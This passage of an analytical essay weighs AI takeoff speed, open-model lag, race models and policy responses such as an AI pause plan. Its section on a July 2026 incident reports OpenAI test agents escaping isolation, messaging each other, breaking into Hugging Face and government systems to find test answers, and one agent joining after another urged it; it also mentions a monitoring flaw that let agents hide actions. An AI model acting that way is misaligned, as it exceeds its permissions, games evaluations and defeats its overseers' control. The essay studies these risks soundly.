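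Later figures for the lag of the best open models are within this range or shorter. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of financial research. One benchmark in one field is weak evidence of general ability. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) makes a broader comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measuring how long open models take to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

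A few months is far less time than most hospitals or power companies need to improve their security. But developers could lengthen the lag. According to @IT, the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has been growing, increasingly for commercial reasons and less for safety checks. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days with Llama 3.1, and never released those of a larger model, Behemoth. A short lag also helps some defenders. When attackers broke into the AI company Hugging Face, safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for help with the response, so it used an open-weight GLM model.

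### The gap between internal and released models

These measurements start when a closed model becomes public. The developer may have been using the model for months by then, so its lead over other projects and the time since the capability first existed could both be longer than they appear. Epoch's index can't show whether this is so, because it scores only models with enough published benchmark results. Its data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI co-mathematician, but no score for it.

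One case shows why the gap matters. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partner organisations had been using it to find and fix faults before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing is consistent with Mythos having found them, but Epoch does not prove that it did.

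Anthropic used the gap to give defenders a head start. Another leader could use it to attack computers whose owners didn't know such a tool existed. We can't infer from this one case how long the gap usually is. Hidden systems would make it even harder for states to observe their rivals well enough for MAIM to work. A government that judged the leader by its public models could believe it was a few weeks behind when it was six months behind.

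### Which risks each combination favours

A large margin and a short diffusion lag can occur together if the leader sells its older models to everybody and keeps a much stronger one for itself. Customers could then misuse the public models, while nobody could match the power of the leader's owners or of the stronger model itself.

Models released by late 2026 suggest that the leader's margin is small and that others catch up within several months. The real margin could be larger because of what the laboratories hold back. The table shows which risk each combination makes relatively larger, assuming that alignment has a reasonable chance of success. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, misalignment is probably the largest risk in all four cells.

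| | Short diffusion lag (months) | Long diffusion lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Large margin** | Misalignment or human seizure of power involving the hidden system, with misuse of the public models as a serious further risk | Misalignment if alignment fails, and human seizure of power if it succeeds |
| **Small margin** | Misuse, and gradual loss of human control as competitors everywhere hand over work to AI | War between near-equal powers, and misalignment if they rush |

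## Whether a slower takeoff lowers misalignment risk or only its share

A slower takeoff could shrink misalignment's share of the total risk by making a misalignment catastrophe less likely, or by making other catastrophes more likely while the misalignment risk stays the same. The table gives invented figures for one fast takeoff and two slow ones, assuming that at most one catastrophe happens.

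| World | Misalignment | Other sources | Total risk | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 5% | 35% | 86% |
| Slow world A | 10% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Slow world B | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% |

In slow world B, misalignment's share of total risk falls from 86% to 60%, although misaligned AI is as dangerous as before. A government that could slow AI down would be glad to reach world A but would regret reaching world B. The share could even fall while the absolute risk of misalignment rose. If misalignment risk and the risk from other sources both rose to 40%, misalignment would make up half of the total.

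These figures also depend on what counts as misalignment. Including gradual disempowerment raises them a good deal in the slow worlds and very little in the fast one.

### Whether faults show up early enough to fix

Some alignment researchers expect a slow takeoff to bring far more people into their field. Before a six-week takeoff, the danger of an AI takeover would not become much more obvious than it is today, so the people who already worry about it would have to do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, companies would sell AI systems with milder versions of the faults that could lead to a takeover, and they would pay engineers to fix those faults. Researchers who worry about catastrophe could then concentrate on problems that companies were likely to neglect.

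Companies would do some alignment work without special foresight. A company that trains a system to answer difficult questions will naturally use its existing systems to help check the answers, or have two systems argue with each other. Alignment researchers have proposed more elaborate versions of both techniques. It is less clear whether companies would develop them far enough to work on a superintelligence.

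Critics of this optimism answer that companies fix the faults people notice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach a system to hide a fault instead of correcting it. If a social network's feed annoys its users with clickbait, the company has a good reason to change it. If the feed shows people only what they already agree with, each user is content, and the problem comes to light only because people can see its effects on others. A fault that nobody could see would survive every round of fixes. On this view, ten years of slow progress might leave the danger no more obvious than at the start.

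The concealment probably wouldn't be perfect. People who use a system every day may well notice that it wants something slightly different from what they want, and visible accidents would alert others. But the benefit of extra time depends on how many faults stay hidden. Suppose a system has ten faults that could lead to a takeover, and each year developers fix half of the ones their tests can detect. If the tests can detect all ten, an average of about 0.3 remain after five years. If the tests can't detect two of them, the average after five years is about 2.25, and it never falls below two.

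Fixes found in weaker systems also have to work in stronger ones. Engineers might make a self-driving car safe with many small patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, and learn nothing that helps with an AI that runs a laboratory.

Some parts of safety research need calendar time, however many people work on them. Researchers have to refine arguments, gather evidence and write textbooks, and every developer with enough computing power has to accept the results. Geologists took decades to accept plate tectonics. A slow takeoff therefore helps, but only if it lasts long enough. If the takeoff takes ten years and the safety research takes eleven, the extra time doesn't prevent the catastrophe.

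### When AI can help with the work

If AI can do much of the safety research, it matters which part of the takeoff is slow. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the group behind *AI 2027*, compares several ways for the American government to slow the country's AI companies. One would require them to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The AI Futures Project thinks a fixed limit like this would add most of its extra time while AI was still fairly weak. It would rather slow the last stages, when hurrying is most dangerous and the available AI can contribute most to alignment and governance.

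Two takeoffs that last five years could carry very different risks. If weak systems improve slowly for four and a half years and then advance rapidly past human ability in the last six months, developers will have had very little time to study systems that could take over, despite years of studying ones that couldn't.

AI might also speed up capability research more than alignment research. Developers can quickly test whether a change makes a system more capable, but checking an argument that a future system will be safe is much harder. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast and alignment research only three times as fast, developers will reach each new level of capability with less than a third of the alignment work they would have done without AI. MIRI's objection to trusting unaligned AI with alignment research also applies however long the takeoff lasts.

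### More developers

A slow takeoff gives more projects time to reach dangerous levels of ability, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of building a misaligned system, the chance that at least one of five does so is about 41%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the reverse argument, that a large population of superintelligences would probably include some on humanity's side. One misaligned system out of five might do little harm if the other four could restrain it. But if one is enough for a catastrophe, each additional developer raises the risk.

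The developers' chances of failure are unlikely to be independent. Later developers may copy methods that worked for the leader, which would lower their chance of failure, but they may also care least about safety.

### A race with no clock

Developers may use extra time to compete instead of making their systems safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a contest between teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. It works like this:

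1. There are *n* teams. Chance gives each one a capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the enmity between teams, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

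A large μ means that skill matters more than recklessness, because a team that abandons all its precautions gains only one point.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × *s* × *e*/μ. But it is also ε more likely to cause a disaster when it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

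*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, adding teams or enmity makes them less careful.

If every team knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by at least Δ, so it would succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake if the leader chooses

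*s* = Δ/*e*

The leader is therefore careful in proportion to its lead, up to complete safety. In the third case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take larger risks.

Putting μ = 2 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
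| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information about capabilities makes disaster more likely here because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues found that the teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, not even their own. But knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

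More teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The result about the gap is worrying for a slow, distributed takeoff, in which rivals may follow each other's products closely and stay within weeks of one another. When Δ is that small, the leader in the model takes few precautions. However, the model doesn't represent time. Teams choose their precautions once and learn nothing about safety during the race, so the result is the same whether the race takes six weeks or fifteen years. The model therefore gives a reason to fear close competition, including among four laboratories in a fast takeoff, but no reason to think that slowness itself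 is dangerous.

### A race in which time matters

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds time to the calculation by modeling a takeoff that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies devotes a constant share of its computing power to making AI more capable, a constant 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speeds up as the AI improves.

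At each moment, the rate of danger is

(danger of using the current model + danger of training a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

Here *e* is the constant 2.718 (approximately), and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows every month. In the main version, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of ability to about 36% of what it would have been. With a delay, developers know more by the time they reach each level, but they also spend more months exposed to the danger of the models they already have.

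Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff as a cumulative hazard *H*, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. When the three companies race, one more month of delay would lower the hazard by about 0.11 through extra knowledge and raise it by about 0.03 through extra exposure, a net reduction of about 0.08.

A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three companies, but they race anyway because each counts only its own third of the loss. Each also keeps the whole benefit of finishing earlier, including a better chance at a commercial prize that only one can win. With the values Gan chose, a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it would reduce the hazard by about 0.083. If the three chose a speed together, they would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025.

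| Who sets the speed | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to the common-rule pace, and its rivals respond | Not given | 57% |
| A common rule that can add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The number of companies also changes the speed of takeoff. Two racing companies take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five take under 15 months, with an 81% chance. So in this model, having more racing projects makes takeoff faster unless something holds them all back. A binding rule would do this. Publishing every discovery immediately would too, because no company could then get ahead, but Gan notes that companies keep some research private and that publication also helps foreign rivals.

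The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. In the same example, outside assessors estimate each company's risk, the government caps it, and the chance of a takeover falls to about 40%. The AI Futures Project said it was highly uncertain and gave the numbers only as an illustration. Gan instead applied the 40% to a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff and chose the rate of safety learning to match. Gan therefore assumed that a year's pause nearly halves the risk.

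The answer depends on that assumption. If companies learn nothing from safety research, every delay in the model adds danger, because they spend longer with AI models they can't make safe. Companies would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, and a slow takeoff would be worse than world B. A lower starting risk changes the answer much less. When Gan started with a risk of 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still reduced it, to about 4%.

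The model leaves out misuse and war, so it doesn't give misalignment's share of the total risk. If we add the invented 2% yearly chance of a misuse catastrophe used earlier, the misuse risk is about 3% over 18 months and 11% over 69 months. Between the 18-month and 69-month cases, misalignment's share of these two risks would fall from about 96% to about 35%, and misalignment risk itself would fall from 75% to 6%. This is an extreme version of world A, and it depends on three companies accepting a rule that leaves them using 0.06% of their computing power to improve their models.

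### Time and political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk under different levels of political support. Ryan Greenblatt, who published the post on the blog of the research group Redwood Research, describes five plans, including a Plan E in which almost nobody tries:

- **Plan A** has strong international cooperation, about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff.
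- **Plan B** has the American government secure a lead of one to three years, which developers use for safety.
- **Plan C** has a leading company spend its lead of two to nine months on alignment, and then hand the work over to AI quickly and perhaps clumsily.
- **Plan D** has a small team inside a company that doesn't much care, working with limited computing power.
- **Plan E** has almost no dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political support.

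The estimated chance of an AI takeover runs from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. The 7% comes from an AI-generated abstract of the post, while Gan also cites the 75%. Both estimates are one researcher's judgement. They fit world A far better than world B, but they don't isolate the effect of speed, because Plan A has more time than Plan E and also has governments that cooperate, developers who race less, and far more people and money for safety. Ten years without safety work might be little better than one year.

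Gan's model allows a comparison because effort and time can be changed separately. If the three companies keep racing but each spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. The companies offset some of the added safety by going faster. If they follow a common rule and still spend only 5%, the risk falls to 6%. Time lowers the risk more than effort does because the model assumes that safety knowledge grows every month, even when companies spend only 5% on it. Someone who doubts that developers would learn much from so little effort has less reason to trust the 6%.

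### Which beliefs lead to which world

Suppose effort and competition are the same in a fast takeoff and a slow one, and alignment needs some unknown amount of work. The slow takeoff then prevents a misalignment catastrophe only if the work takes longer than the fast takeoff but less time than the slow one. In the table of invented figures, the change from the fast world to world A implies a 20% chance that the work takes between, say, six weeks and fifteen years. World B implies no chance of this, so either six weeks is enough or fifteen years is too little.

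People who expect alignment to be very easy or practically impossible should expect a slow takeoff to make little difference to the absolute risk. MIRI is close to the view that it is practically impossible, at least with present methods. *Success without dignity* is more optimistic, and argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the alignment research field and its influence hardly grow. Extra time matters most to people who expect the difficulty to be somewhere in between. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports Kokotajlo's view that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that we won't have enough on the present course. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* accordingly recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

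World B could also come about if extra time lowers the risk but competition raises it again. Developers might learn enough to cut the risk from 30% to 10%, then raise it again by taking bigger gambles because their rivals had caught up.

The effect on misalignment risk therefore depends largely on why the takeoff is slow. If governments and companies agree to slow down, they get both more time and less racing, and world A is the better guess for anyone who thinks alignment is difficult but solvable. If the takeoff is slow only because AI is hard to improve, developers may race throughout, and the absolute risk could stay close to its level in the fast world. Gan expects this problem to persist despite the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, because the accord requires audits but does not limit speed.

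## How accidents, attacks and warnings change the speed and the number of leaders

A warning event is a visible accident, attack or near miss that changes what developers, governments or the public do. Their reaction can slow a takeoff, speed it up or change who is leading it. Forecasts of which AI risk is largest often assume instead that the takeoff speed and the number of leading projects are fixed.

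Suppose a forecaster gives a distributed takeoff a 70% chance because several companies are nearly level today. She also expects a 50% chance of a serious misuse disaster during the takeoff, and a 50% chance that the government would respond to one by merging the leading projects. A quarter of the distributed futures then become concentrated, which lowers her 70% to 52.5%. Misuse disasters are also more likely when more people have access to dangerous AI, so a distributed takeoff raises the chance of a disaster that could lead to a merger.

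Warning events can do little during a six-week takeoff, which might end before a legislature holds its first hearing. They matter most in slow takeoffs and in the years before a fast one.

### How each response moves the risks

The invented figures below give the chance of catastrophe from each source after a warning event, assuming that at most one catastrophe happens.

| Response to the warning | Misuse | War | Misalignment | Human seizure of power | Total |
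|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does much | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 30% |
| The leading countries agree to slow down | 12% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 24% |
| One state centralises AI | 3% | 8% | 9% | 10% | 30% |
| The race speeds up | 12% | 10% | 16% | 6% | 44% |

An agreed slowdown lowers the risks from misalignment and war but may do little about misuse, because people can still use the models already on sale. Misuse's share of the total risk therefore rises from 40% to 50%.

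If a government responded to a terrorist attack by restricting public models, as in Barak's scenario, and also moved the best work into one secure project, misuse would fall sharply. But fewer outsiders could spot the system's faults or a plot to abuse it, and rival states would have a new reason to attack. Total risk would be the same as if there had been little response, but human seizure of power would be the largest risk instead of the smallest.

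People could also take a warning as proof that AI is a powerful weapon. Scott Alexander recalls in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that in April 2025 he expected AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism did. He thought governments would then face intense pressure to step in, which would be bad for open-source developers and for people who want a pause, since no government would want to fall behind China's automated hackers.

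### The July break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It intended the AI agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and the effort did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. One agent recognised that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another told it to.

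In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a security problem in early July did not understand how much the messages mattered, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had systems that monitor a model's written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It now believes its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

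The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. Until then, the public could not tell whether the attack came from a criminal, a foreign state or a test that had gone wrong. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. A government that suspected a hostile power might have retaliated within those five days.

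Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their analysis was not an independent check on how OpenAI had handled the signs in May and June.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. The agents pursued goals that their developers had not intended, so this was a case of misalignment. OpenAI also warned that other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable and that people could use them for deliberate attacks. The event is therefore evidence about misuse too. It might lead a developer worried about misalignment to pause training, but make a security agency worried about foreign attackers want the same model sooner.

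Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July. OpenAI's agents had also got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian news report from Veja.

### What the companies did

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It also moved staff to security and alignment and put its largest planned training run on hold. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks and the hold ended on 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

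In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the model's escape to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most.

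These pauses slowed development briefly and had no visible effect on the number of leading projects. We can estimate how far they set a project back using the same doubling times as before. If capability doubles every four months, a project that stops completely for two weeks ends up about 8% below where it would have been. If capability doubles every month, the same pause leaves it about 27% below. OpenAI kept doing smaller training runs, so it probably lost less. But a pause that a company can accept now would set it back much further in a fast takeoff, when it might need the time most.

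OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again. METR and Redwood Research said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI's pauses also didn't oblige anyone else to stop, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

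The events of 2026 show that leading companies will sometimes stop for a few weeks after a scare, even though stopping sets them back somewhat. They don't show that a company would stop for six months or wait while a rival caught up.

Some of the companies' leaders wanted to go further. In June, before the break-in, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared politics to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to do the same.

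Evaluators may find faults that a company has missed, but they don't slow it down unless somebody acts on what they find. The coordination Amodei wanted could change the speed of the whole industry. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Elon Musk and Altman endorsed his call for a slowdown, while President Trump rejected claims that AI could take over the world and said that America could not let China take the lead.

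### What the governments did

The American government had begun to react before July. Anthropic had limited Mythos to a small group of trusted partners. In early June it added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026), and Trump issued an order on frontier models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed. Limiting access lengthens the diffusion lag without slowing the developer or reducing the number of leading projects, so it is a mild form of the centralisation in the table.

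After the break-in, six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it provides for audits, internal controls and board oversight, all voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the companies' terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

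On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. None of these commitments limits speed, as Gan noted, or the number of competitors, so the accord has not changed either. It could still reduce misalignment risk at a given speed if the new controls catch agents that exceed their permissions.

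In September, the United States and China also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He also said the two countries would keep competing. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, negotiators still had to settle the details of the channel, according to Veja.

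After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle" AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The two countries still disagreed over American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which help the United States stay ahead.

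By December 2026 these talks had not slowed either country or changed which one was leading, but they could still make war less likely. If a laboratory's agents attacked a system in the other country, a working channel could let the laboratory's government explain within hours instead of days. That would help only if the laboratory had noticed the attack, and OpenAI's security alert came a week after its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

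### Plan A

In July 2026, just before the break-in became public, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends delaying superintelligence by ten years. Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten. The plan relies on warning events. In its story, several shocks like the announcement of Mythos convince the American government that it is losing control, but China would get ahead if the United States slowed down alone. So the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly.

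The agreement assumes that each side will cheat if it can. It works like this:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They find the existing chips, mostly from customer records and the size of data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which the other side can inspect.
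4. They set a shared ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it in both countries at the same time.

Companies would keep training and selling models below the ceiling, and people everywhere could use them. In the mid-2030s development would pause at about the level of the best human minds. AIs at that level would then work on alignment and other problems inside data centres they could not escape. The AI Futures Project expects to trust them with more around 2040.

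The plan also limits how long to wait. Treaties can collapse, as New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, did. China might use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed to develop a dangerous AI, though the AI Futures Project thinks this would take over a decade. Better methods would eventually let people train such a system on ordinary research computers, which no inspector could track.

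Plan A would therefore slow the last part of the takeoff and keep two powers nearly level, with many companies below them. The parties would also restrict AI-driven economic growth to monitored zones, because unequal growth could undo the balance. An economy growing at 150% a year would be about nine times as large after ten years as one that started at the same size and grew at 100%. Around 2040, aligned AI systems would take charge of some basic powers of the state, such as control of nuclear weapons, while human governments kept day-to-day policy. The plan is bipolar until then. After that, a great deal depends on whether the AI is aligned.

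By the table's logic, Plan A should lower the risk from misalignment and war if both sides keep to it. Its effect on the risk of humans seizing power is less certain. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked who would adjust the ceiling from day to day, and what would stop them from abusing that power. Another objected that the plan fights concentrated power by concentrating power even more. The AI Futures Project answers in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research practices and would not make every company use the same approach to alignment. These regulators would have less power than the commenters feared, but they would still decide what counted as too dangerous.

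Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the American and Chinese governments would agree to the plan. It gives China access to algorithms and gives Chinese companies time to catch up, which would make it attractive to China and unacceptable to the United States. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as a way to hold China back.

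Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies should preserve such a lead by stopping Chinese companies from evading export controls and from training their models on the output of American ones. It thinks this might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If capability doubles every four months, that would be an 8-fold to 64-fold advantage, a far larger change in polarity than anything that happened in 2026. A lead that large would bring the same trade-off between time for safety and concentrated power as the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

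So far neither government has come close to Plan A. The American government has now seen both Mythos and the break-in, and its main responses have been a voluntary accord and a channel for reporting incidents. Perhaps Plan A would take a worse shock, or perhaps Alexander's case for it depends mostly on his assumption that America makes only good decisions.

### Whether small incidents make people less careful

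People might instead learn from small incidents that AI accidents are tolerable. If every year AI becomes more capable and some agents misbehave without causing a catastrophe, warnings will start to look alarmist. People will also depend on AI more and have more to lose by stopping. In this view, a slow takeoff is dangerous partly because there is never an obvious moment to stop. Before the first atomic test, physicists worked out whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They had a single event to check, whereas AI developers take many small steps that each look much like the last.

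This reaction can be reasonable from the perspective of the people who have it. Suppose someone initially thinks an escape by AI agents has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and gives that guess as much weight as ten observed escapes. After twenty harmless escapes, the estimate should fall to about 3%. This calculation works if all the escapes involve similar systems, but it is misleading if each system is stronger than the one before, because twenty escapes by agents that could not have caused a catastrophe are weak evidence about an agent that could.

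Events in the weeks before the break-in give this view some support. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. But OpenAI says the news did not reach the right people, which is a different fault from getting used to danger. The September pause also counts against the view, because OpenAI stopped training again after a much smaller incident than the one in July. However, by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and such frequent notices may soon attract little attention.

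If people get used to small incidents, the takeoff continues at the same speed until something much worse happens, and the response may then be sudden and badly designed. The Centre for Future Generations describes one such future, in which open AI systems fuel cyberattacks, people lose trust and a backlash follows. One obvious form of backlash is to centralise AI development, but a government acting in a panic would have little time to put checks on the people in charge.

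One defence is to decide in advance what would count as too much. In July, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten who doubted that a rapid takeoff was coming promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI raised economic growth above 10% a year, pushed unemployment above 20%, or posed far greater security threats than Mythos did. Another reader advised him to set a limit for cyberattacks too, so that he would notice when AI passed it. He replied that rogue AI hacking was basically fiction, but that he would change his mind if an agent broke out of its confinement and secretly copied itself to other computers. OpenAI's agents did break out that month, but the company's summary mentions no model copying itself, so he could reasonably say that AI had not passed his limit.

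OpenAI has since adopted a more precise rule for its staff. After the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule makes it harder for people to talk themselves out of stopping, but it covers only OpenAI, which can change it.

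## What AI progress since 2020 has shown, and how attention to each risk moved

Most arguments about takeoff speed predate good measurements of AI progress. The best-known measurement now is METR's time horizon, an estimate of the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. METR uses mostly software tasks and measures their length by how long skilled people take to finish them.

### How fast AI has improved

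METR estimates that in 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people about two seconds, and that in 2020 GPT-3 could complete tasks that take nine seconds. GPT-4 reached about four minutes in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026. The length of task that models could complete doubled roughly every seven months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and a little faster than every five months after that.

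Other estimates also show a speed-up around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 online post, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies are already using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. There were no very large jumps, although several companies had by then trained models much bigger than GPT-4.

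The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at fourteen and a half hours, then revised it to twelve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

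The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from the scale. But the pace did not fall in 2025, when the best models were already past that stretch.

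A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rises about as steadily. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025 by OpenAI's tracking, and 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch AI's. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. At either growth rate, the horizon would then double about every four months, which agrees with the recent METR trend.

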